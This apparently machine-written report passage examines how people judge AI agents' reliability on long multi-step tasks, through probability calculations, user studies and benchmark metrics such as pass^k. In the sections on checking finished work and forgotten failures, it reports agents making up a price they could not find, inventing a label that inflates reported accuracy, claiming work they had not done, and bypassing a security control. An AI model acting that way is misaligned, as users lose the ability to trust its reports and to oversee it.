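The correct answer is also less certain for agents. Draws of marbles from different boxes are independent, and a bad draw can't be repaired. If the invoice agent noticed and repaired 80% of its errors, it would complete 50 steps about 82% of the time instead of 36%. A user who anchored on the 98% success rate per step and guessed 80% would then be about right, though for the wrong reason. Nilsson and colleagues see no reason why dependence between events should change how people combine probabilities. Even if they are right, dependence changes how far people's estimates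 are from the correct answer.

The Basel students and users of agents may differ most in what they learn from experience. The students watched single marbles and never saw the result of a joint draw, so they could not discover that their joint estimates were too high. Users of agents see few of the individual steps but do see finished jobs, which could correct their expectations if they recognize the failures and have seen enough runs of the length they are judging.

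## What a few successes on short tasks can show

A firm that has never measured its agent's per-step reliability may still have seen it complete a few short tasks. Suppose the invoice agent has done ten tasks of five steps each, such as matching a bill with its order and recording the result, and the firm has checked all ten and found no errors. The firm now has to decide whether to give the agent the 50-step reconciliation. From this record, it can calculate a cautious lower limit of 5% for the agent's success rate on the long job, and a best estimate of about 50%.

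### The lowest success rate that fits the record

An agent with per-step reliability p gets N steps right in a row with probability p^N. The lower p is, the more surprising a flawless record becomes. A common convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is the *95% lower bound*. It satisfies p^N = 0.05, so

p = 0.05^(1/N).

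An agent with this reliability completes m further steps with probability p^m, so the lower bound on its success rate is

0.05^(m/N).

The ten short tasks contain N = 50 steps, and the reconciliation needs m = 50 more, so the exponent is 1 and the lower bound is 5%. The matching per-step reliability is 94.2%, and an agent that reliable finishes only one 50-step job in 20. For a job of any length, a flawless record with the same number of steps gives a lower bound of 5%.

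The true rate is probably higher than this lower bound, so the bound is not a forecast. For any given agent, this method sets the bound too high in at most one trial out of 20, which doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is above 5%.

The firm can calculate the bound without counting steps by treating the reconciliation as ten more tasks like the ten it has seen. The bound is then 0.05^(10/10), or 5% again.

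### A best estimate

To get a single estimate, the firm needs a *prior*, meaning a belief about p from before the first trial. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N correct steps, each value gets a weight proportional to p^N, its chance of producing that record. The estimated chance of m further correct steps is the average of p^m under these weights:

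∫₀¹ p^(N+m) dp / ∫₀¹ p^N dp = (N + 1) / (N + m + 1).

For 50 steps after 50 correct ones, this is 51/101, or about 50%.

The firm can reach the same answer one step at a time. With m = 1, the formula gives the next step a 51/52 chance of success, or 98.1%. If that step succeeds, the record grows to 51 correct steps, and the chance for the following step rises to 52/53. When the firm multiplies all 50 fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 51/101. Raising 98.1% to the 50th power instead gives only 38%. That is too low for the same reason that multiplying an average success rate by itself underestimates success on tasks of mixed difficulty. Here the mixture is of agents the firm might have, rather than tasks.

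| Flawless five-step tasks | Steps | Lower bound for the 50-step job | Estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | below 0.001% | 18% |
| 10 | 50 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 100 | 22% | 67% |
| 50 | 250 | 55% | 83% |
| 100 | 500 | 74% | 91% |
| 300 | 1,500 | 90% | 97% |

The two figures are far apart after ten tasks because very different agents could have produced the same record. An agent with p = 0.98 completes ten such tasks without an error 36% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 does so 95% of the time.

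Unlike the lower bound, the estimate depends on a prior. Before any trial, a uniform prior on p gives the agent a 1 in 51 chance of completing the 50-step job, which is pessimistic for a product sold for this purpose. If the firm instead considers every success rate on the 50-step job equally likely at the start, its estimate begins at 50% and rises to 67% after the ten tasks. A higher estimate would need evidence beyond the ten tasks, such as published results on similar jobs.

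### When the record does not transfer

Both formulas assume that the steps of the long job are like those of the short tasks. The agent that gets 99.9% of its lookups right but only 95% of the ten harder steps completes the reconciliation 58% of the time. If the ten trial tasks consist only of lookups, it will probably complete them all. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. After 1,500 flawless lookups, the formula would give a lower bound of 90% on a success rate that is actually 58%.

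Sinha and colleagues found that steps can also become harder just because the run is long. But a long run can help an agent too. When the invoice agent compares the month's total with the ledger, it may find a wrong amount that it would have missed in a five-step task.

The formulas also require a complete record from an unchanged agent. If the firm tried 15 tasks but remembers only the 10 that worked, the calculation doesn't apply. If the model changes, the firm has to start counting again.

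### Failures too rare to appear in a small sample

An agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time fails about one five-step task in ten, so ten trials often contain no failure. People who decide from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, and one explanation is that their samples are too small to include any. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) gives the example of a tourist who has a 1 in 200 chance per day of catching a tropical disease and may stay for several days without catching it. If small samples were the whole explanation, people would take fewer risks when shown more results.

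Yechiam and colleagues tested this with 89 students, who each made 200 choices between buttons in a safe area and buttons in a risky one. A safe button nearly always cost 2 pennies. A risky button usually cost 1 penny, but one press in 200 cost 200 pennies. The average cost was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. One group saw only the results of their own choices. On every other turn, a second group also saw the result of one random button from each area, and a third group also saw a summary of all 130 buttons in each area.

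Students who saw one additional result per area chose risky buttons 39% more often than those who saw none. Those who saw the full summaries chose them 34% more often, even though nearly half of these summaries would have included at least one 200-penny loss (1 − 0.995^130 is 48%). When the risky area had frequent small losses instead of a rare large one, the extra information made very little difference.

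Yechiam and colleagues suggest this is because people go by how often an option comes out ahead, and the risky area did so almost every time. If that is right, a long list of small completed jobs could make a user bolder despite an occasional failure. However, the students who took the risk didn't lose by it on average, so the experiment shows what made them choose the risky area but not that the choice was a mistake.

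### How far people revise their expectations

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people learn from each success or failure of an AI system. Their 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. For each item, they could answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The AI was a simulation that answered 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions correctly.

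Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the amount by which each result should move a person's expectation, but applying it requires knowing how firm that expectation was. Biswas and colleagues inferred that firmness by asking people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. People then revised their expectations in the right direction, but by only 52% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers gave figures between 47% and 49%.

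Users who update too slowly on both successes and failures can end up with either too much or too little confidence. A user who starts with a uniform prior on the success rate for short tasks expects a 50% chance of success. After ten successes in a row, Bayes' rule puts the chance for the next short task at 11/12, or 92%. If the user raises their estimate by only 52% of that increase, they end up at about 72% and underrate the agent. A user who starts out expecting nearly perfect work will overrate the agent after a few failures, because they won't lower their estimate enough.

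Even the user who stops at 72% could be too optimistic about a long job if they apply that figure to it unchanged. If the reconciliation is equivalent to ten more short tasks, the uniform prior gives it a 52% chance of success (11/21). People tend to make the same mistake with conjunctive events, which happen only if every part does.

Participants also carried their expectations from one kind of task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, their rating at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. Expecting no carryover at all is a strict standard, since good results in one area may be some evidence of general ability. But the carryover could mislead a firm that has used its agent only to tidy up emails and now wants it to reconcile invoices.

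### From one answer to a different question

Users also have to judge when success on one kind of task is evidence about another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgments. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

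For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and focused on those pairs. The model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about color would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would lower their expectations.

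This is evidence against the idea that people readily infer success on hard tasks from success on easy ones. Vafa and colleagues also report weaker evidence for overconfidence. They compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when the comparison weighted mistakes and correct answers equally, but worst when it heavily penalized misplaced confidence. However, the scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from the trained model, not from people who had used GPT-4.

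Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that some results count for more than others because people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People then see failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and success on a hard task as a sign of high ability.

In a test with 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%, while the average person solved 67%. Whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. They lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it succeed on a hard problem than on an easy one.

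In a second experiment, people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to the AI or to a human, and learned each time whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Even after dozens of results, some participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds, and a humanlike presentation made this mistake more common. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers like a person, 34% of participants made it, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a "black box".

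The effect can also make people too cautious. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but half of the participants saw mistakes a person might reasonably make, and the other half saw unreasonable ones. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, which is a reasonable mistake, or recommend a brand of baby food, which is not. After seeing reasonable mistakes, 49% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles. After seeing unreasonable ones, 39% did, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

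The AI models in both studies are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The findings are about how people reason, which may change more slowly, though Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalize differently as they learn more about AI.

Neither study varied the length of a task, so what follows is an extrapolation from problems that the AI answered one at a time. If people regard long jobs as hard, the habit that Dreyfuss and Raux describe would make them expect less of an agent on those jobs. But reconciling 20 invoices is more tedious than difficult for a person. Someone who has watched an agent solve a hard problem in a few steps might therefore assume it can easily handle a long series of simple ones.

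### Successes that nobody checked

The participants who worked with Biswas and colleagues' simulation, and those who made the 60 choices, learned the outcome every time, but people who use agents often don't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, a chat model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

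The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation. In Experiments 1 and 2, they had been unsure about the question. In Experiment 3, they had been confident and correct, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer each time? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
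| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

People who received no feedback trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times about as much as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the strongest evidence because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times with different participants.

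Even without feedback, people noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But rejecting more of the wrong answers didn't make them more skeptical on the last question. They apparently needed confirmation that the adviser had been wrong before they trusted it less.

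Experiment 4 shows how much people trusted an AI adviser at the start, but not what happens without feedback, because everyone received it. When the adviser disagreed with people in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After four right answers, it persuaded them 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. If users of agents also start with high trust, a few successes may maintain high expectations more than create them.

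These advisers were not agents, and they gave wrong answers because Jones and colleagues had told them to. Participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right. A firm that risks paying the wrong bill would probably check more carefully.

Still, a user who accepts an agent's reports without checking them is in a similar position to the people who received no feedback. If one run in ten is a silent failure, as in Advani's customer-service tests, a user who accepts ten reports has a 65% chance of counting at least one failure as a success.

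Suppose one of the firm's ten short tasks contained a single wrong step that nobody noticed. With 49 correct steps and one error, the 50-step job's chance of success under the uniform prior is (50 × 51) / (100 × 101), or 25%, instead of 50%. The lower bound falls from 5% to 0.8%.

Silent failures also make a record that looks perfect more likely. An agent with p = 0.98 has a 36% chance of actually completing all ten tasks. If half of its failed tasks look like successes, the firm has a 61% chance of seeing ten apparent successes.

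### Errors that people can see

Visible errors have the opposite effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the diagram correctly. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what using the tool was worth to them.

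| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows what someone would bid if they cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. People bid less than this in every group, so they did not seem overconfident even after nine successes in ten attempts. The gap was largest where the tool had done best. People may have bid low partly because they disliked risk or doubted their own prompts, so the bids don't directly measure how often they expected the tool to succeed.

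The bids also changed less than the success rate did. Four additional errors lowered the matching bid by 20 cents but the actual bids by only 6 cents, which is consistent with the slow revision that Biswas and colleagues found.

The average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, too close to count as a difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to deter people more, as Dreyfuss and Raux's theory would predict. Those errors did lower people's ratings of AI's expected usefulness more than errors on complex diagrams did, so they may affect opinions more than choices.

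Before they bid, all participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. A firm has such a summary only if it checks the agent's work, and it cannot become more cautious in response to failures it misses.

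## What studies of agent users show about their expectations

Studies of agent users show that people often accept wrong results as correct, but also that many people distrust agents. None shows whether people's expectations are less accurate for long tasks than for short ones. Testing whether people expect too much of agents on long tasks would require asking them how likely a run is to succeed, varying the number of steps, and comparing their answers with the agent's measured success rate. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though the search for one was limited.

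Some of these studies measured beliefs about success, while others measured trust or behavior. Researchers can check a belief about success against what the agent goes on to do, but a trust rating, such as four out of five for reliability, has no correct value. Behavior depends on beliefs, but also on how hard the work is to check and how much harm a mistake would do. The firm might think its invoice agent has only a 40% chance of reconciling the month correctly and still hand over the job, because checking the result is quick. It might also keep a job that the agent would probably do well, because a mistake would be expensive.

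People who delegate more to agents are not necessarily too optimistic about them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The share of interactions in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. Agents also improved during those months, so users may have delegated more because the agents were better.

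### The missing experiment

The experiment needs tasks of the same kind but different lengths, such as invoice jobs of 5, 20 and 80 steps. Researchers would run the agent many times at each length to measure its success rate. Participants would watch it complete three of the five-step jobs correctly, then estimate how many out of 100 jobs of each length it would finish without a mistake. A second group would make the same estimates without seeing any jobs, to separate the effect of watching the successes from the expectations people already had.

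The table shows what the answers might be compared with if the agent gets 98% of its steps right and the multiplication rule holds.

| Length of job | Agent's success rate | Estimate from a uniform prior after three flawless five-step jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 90% | 76% |
| 20 steps | 67% | 44% |
| 80 steps | 20% | 17% |

Someone who ignored length and answered 90% every time would be right about the 5-step jobs, 23 points too high on the 20-step jobs and 70 points too high on the 80-step jobs. The hypothesis predicts this widening gap. Someone who simply overrated the agent would overestimate its success on the short jobs too.

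The uniform-prior estimates show how much confidence 15 correct steps justify without any other information. For the longest job, an answer of 20 would be accurate, while 60 would be far higher than the demonstration supports. Asking participants whether they would pay for the agent to do each job would show how closely their behavior follows their beliefs.

Participants' guesses have to be compared with success rates from real runs, because the multiplication rule can be badly wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) already has suitable tasks, in which agents work through chains of requests to other software, and it builds chains of different lengths from the same segments. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average, so the rule predicts a pass rate of about 35% on 20-segment chains. The measured rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which checks only the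 end of the chain and the earlier results that later work depends on. A participant who guessed 70% would seem far too optimistic compared with the rule's prediction but would be close to the measured rate.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) puts a similar question to the models themselves, asking each for the probability that an agent built on it will complete a whole task, such as fixing a bug.

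### Trust in a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest to asking people for the odds of end-to-end success. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. At the planning stage, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome.

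The comparison is clearest for the 63 people who could do neither, because they could not affect the result. The table gives their answers, calculated from the per-task scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | 94% | 95% |
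| Return flights | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |
| Average | 87% | 54% |

People clearly could not tell which tasks would fail. More than 80% trusted the plans for the currency trades and the trip, which almost never worked. But the 33-point difference between the averages does not measure overconfidence, because someone could answer yes without being certain. If everyone had given every plan a 54% chance, they might all have answered yes, and their beliefs would have been accurate on average.

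The plan for the currency trades put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one trade out. The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a problem that users couldn't have found by reading the plan. He et al. suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

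He and colleagues scored these answers against the quality of the plan instead of the final result. By that standard, participants in all groups judged the plans correctly only 50% of the time. But this counts trusting the credit card payment plan as a mistake, even though the plan worked in 78% of the runs shown in the table despite its flaw. The outcome is a fairer test because participants were asked about the outcome.

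Watching the agent work helped people judge it somewhat better. For the currency trades, 89% of the 63 people trusted the plan and 52% trusted the result after the execution, though every result was wrong. Across all groups and tasks, people judged the execution correctly 64% of the time. Those who could edit the plan or correct the agent's actions were less confident in the stage they could change, but their trust didn't match the results any better.

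The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so we can infer little about current agents from its success rates. He and colleagues also did not vary the number of steps. All six jobs were short, so people could trust an agent too much even when they weren't judging a long task by its success on short ones. If the same happens with longer jobs, researchers would need the five-step condition in the missing experiment to measure how much of the overestimate comes from length.

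### Confidence and accuracy in checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested how well people recognize an agent's mistakes. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent three set tasks and could step in at any time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and made one up. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

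In the second study, participants looked at individual finished runs, with a summary of what the agent had done, and judged whether its answer was correct. Across three kinds of summary, they recognized 92% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence of a correct result, since an agent can search the right websites in the right order and still copy down the wrong price.

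A user who overlooked errors at this rate would misjudge long tasks much more than short ones, because long tasks fail more often. Suppose a user checks the agent from the missing experiment, recognizes right and wrong results as often as these participants did, and accepts every wrong result they don't recognize as wrong.

| Length of job | Actual success rate | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
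| 5 steps | 90% | 87% |
| 20 steps | 67% | 77% |
| 80 steps | 20% | 57% |

This user would slightly underestimate the agent's reliability on short jobs and think it nearly three times as reliable as it is on the longest ones, even after trying it at every length and keeping a complete record. The calculation assumes that errors are equally easy to spot in runs of any length, but they may be harder to spot in long ones, since participants in the first study complained that the agent's records were long and repetitive.

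For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that lists what the task requires and what the agent assumed. With it, people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but the effect on their accuracy was too small to be meaningful (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a user's confidence after checking a run can be a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

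### A defect that skilled workers missed

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants had 30 minutes and a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left.

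Left to itself, the agent tended to invent a label for "likely to leave" from facts such as an employee's working patterns, then train a model to predict that label from the same facts. The model's reported accuracy was about 90% or more, but it had only recovered a rule the agent had made up. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had this defect in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four with relevant expertise. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognized or deliberately avoided the problem.

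Ma and colleagues chose this task because it reliably produced the defect, so the 73% figure is not an estimate of how often such work is defective. The result does show that an error can improve the number a user might rely on to check the work, here the model's accuracy. In a separate exercise without AI, most participants caught mistakes stated openly in a written analysis, but nobody noticed that the text interpreting one result did not match the near-zero correlations beside it. A user of the invoice agent would miss a similar error by checking that the report mentions every supplier without comparing the amounts with the bills.

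Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. They rated their confidence in finished work rather than forecasting success, and a sample of 20 people from one company can only suggest a pattern. If the pattern is real, users' confidence in a finished job may partly reflect the trust they started with, and treating that confidence as new evidence would make their expectations harder to correct.

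People's accounts of how they delegate also differed from their behavior. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate, from one to five, how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, then rated their actual involvement on the same scale. The 12 people with less expertise were on average about one point less involved than they had said. Seven of them had overstated their involvement, and none had understated it. One designer described a human-led way of working but sent only two prompts, the first of which contained a copy of the entire task. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference, because the question was about people's usual work. Even so, surveys about whether users check an agent's work could overstate how many failures those users would catch.

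### Failures that users overlook or forget

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both commercial agents, for two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development. The researchers measured how usable participants found the agents and recorded their comments, but did not ask them how likely the agents were to succeed.

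People were generally impressed, even when they could not complete the task. None of them had used an agent before, so their opinions could not have come from earlier successes, though the novelty may have made them generous. They could also rate an agent highly without considering its work finished. Manus scored 90.6 out of 100 for usability on the slide task, the highest score in the study, but almost nobody was ready to present the slides without changes.

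Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, and many of those whose errors happened while Operator was controlling a browser didn't notice them. Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Some people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users who blame something other than the agent have little reason to expect less of it next time.

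Even experienced users have trouble remembering failures. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. They then asked 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific example that fit the study's definition, and the participants' answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds.

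Participants remembered more when they read examples. Each person read about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them.

| Response | Number of ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | 51% |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | 31% |
| Found it implausible | 64 | 18% |

Every kind of failure in the survey had happened to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologize too much had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a kind of failure on their own was unrelated to how many reported it after reading an example. Someone who estimates an agent's success rate from memory may therefore forget some failures, though people forget successes too, and the survey did not test how many.

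Participants also expected the most serious failures, such as agents reporting work they had not done, to be the hardest to notice. In one case described on Reddit, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged. The kinds of failure that participants considered easier to notice were also the ones more of them had experienced. Those failures may be more common, or people may have missed more of the others.

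These figures don't measure how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues studied how agents carried out delegated work, and they excluded tasks beyond an agent's ability, such as a coding problem it couldn't solve. Calling a failure plausible is also not the same as estimating its probability. A user might find it entirely plausible that the invoice agent would skip a bill and still greatly underestimate the chance of it.

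### Evidence against general optimism

Many people in these studies were wary of agents. Several of the first-time users whom Shome and colleagues observed doubted the information they received or had low expectations of what the agents could do. One questioned an offer to rent a car for $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist. When Operator started writing code to make slides, a third lost confidence that it would produce what he wanted. Some also refused to give an agent their passwords, but they may have been worried about security even if they expected the task to succeed.

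People with little trust in an agent sometimes delegated to it anyway. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the participant least comfortable delegating was a designer with little experience of data analysis. She left most of the work to the agent because she didn't know how to do it. She finished with a reasonably complete result but rated her confidence in it at one out of five, so how much she delegated was a poor guide to her expectations.

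A visible failure can make people more cautious, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Mittal and colleagues surveyed agent users about how likely they would be to delegate again after various failures. Bypassing a security control was the strongest deterrent, with an average of 2.1 on a scale from one (extremely unlikely) to five (extremely likely). The survey did not check whether people later did what they said they would.

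Other results from the same survey suggest that distrust after a failure may not last. People who had experienced a given kind of failure considered it less serious than those who had only read about it, and were almost a point more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to limit the damage. One had become more cautious rather than more optimistic, and had started to review every change the agent made instead of trusting its summary. But Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent agent users, so the survey excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

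## Which reliability figures to report

A firm choosing an agent often sees a single number, such as a 70% success rate on a benchmark. Two agents with the same score can behave very differently on the firm's own work. Several other figures are available, and the right one depends on how the firm plans to use the agent.

| Figure | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step accuracy | How often is a single action right? | It depends on what counts as a step, and 98% per step can mean 36% over 50 steps |
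| End-to-end success on one attempt | How often does one run succeed on tasks like these? | The average may combine tasks the agent always passes with tasks it always fails |
| 50% time horizon | At what task length does the agent succeed half the time? | Readers may take it for a length the agent handles dependably |
| 80% or higher horizon | At what length does it succeed that often? | A few faulty tasks or a different fitted curve can change it a lot |
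| Success rate by task length | How do the odds change as tasks get longer? | The long tasks may be a different kind of work from the short ones |

Per-step accuracy mainly helps developers find the actions that fail most often. Users care about finished tasks, so they need the end-to-end rate, preferably for their own kind of work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. One model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 57% of runs overall, but in 82% on retail tasks and 41% on IT support for a bank's staff.

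A time horizon is a task length, but users usually have a task already and want to know the success rate. That is easier to read from a curve of success rate against task length. The curve can also show differences between agents that perform about the same on short tasks. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air completed 95% of short tasks and DeepSeek V3 completed 93%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air completed 67% and DeepSeek V3 completed 80%.

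### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. With one attempt per task, both score about 70%, and only repeated attempts at the same tasks show the difference.

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for a single task

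pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| pass@3 | 97% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 34% | 70% |

Agent A fails three times in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so retrying nearly always works. Retrying never helps agent B, but once it has completed a task, it will complete that task again.

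Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that one must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Cubing the overall 70% gives 34% for both agents, which is the wrong pass^3 for agent B. But if the firm gives either agent three different tasks picked at random, the chance that it completes all three is 34%.

Pass@k became common in tests of code generation, where a program can try many candidate solutions. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. According to Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of completing every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight attempts, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

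Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, and two of their models resemble the invented pair.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 58% | 57% |
| pass@20 | 71% | 94% |
| pass^20 | 47% | 18% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks failed in all 20 runs | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B, with mixed results on only 129 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408.

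### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

The pass^20 figures in the table are slightly too high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power instead of counting the tasks on which the model passed all 20 runs. A task with 19 successes therefore contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, even though one run failed. By direct count, GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks (45.6%), and Kimi-K3 did so on 13.4%.

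The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With c successes in N runs, that share is C(c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For seven successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, while cubing the observed 70% gives 34%. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average because the observed rate varies by chance.

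Li and colleagues knew about this bias and accepted it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to compare. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but the lower figures are better for a user who wants to know how often all 20 runs will succeed.

Repeated runs also can't replace a wide range of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate on tasks of that kind. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the test had sampled only 20 tasks.

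### Choosing a figure for the way people use the agent

Someone who runs a task once and accepts the result needs the single-attempt success rate. Pass@k may not show improvements that matter to them. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further, its single-attempt success rate rose from 52% to 61%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no significant difference in pass@5, and pass@20 barely changed. The training had made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

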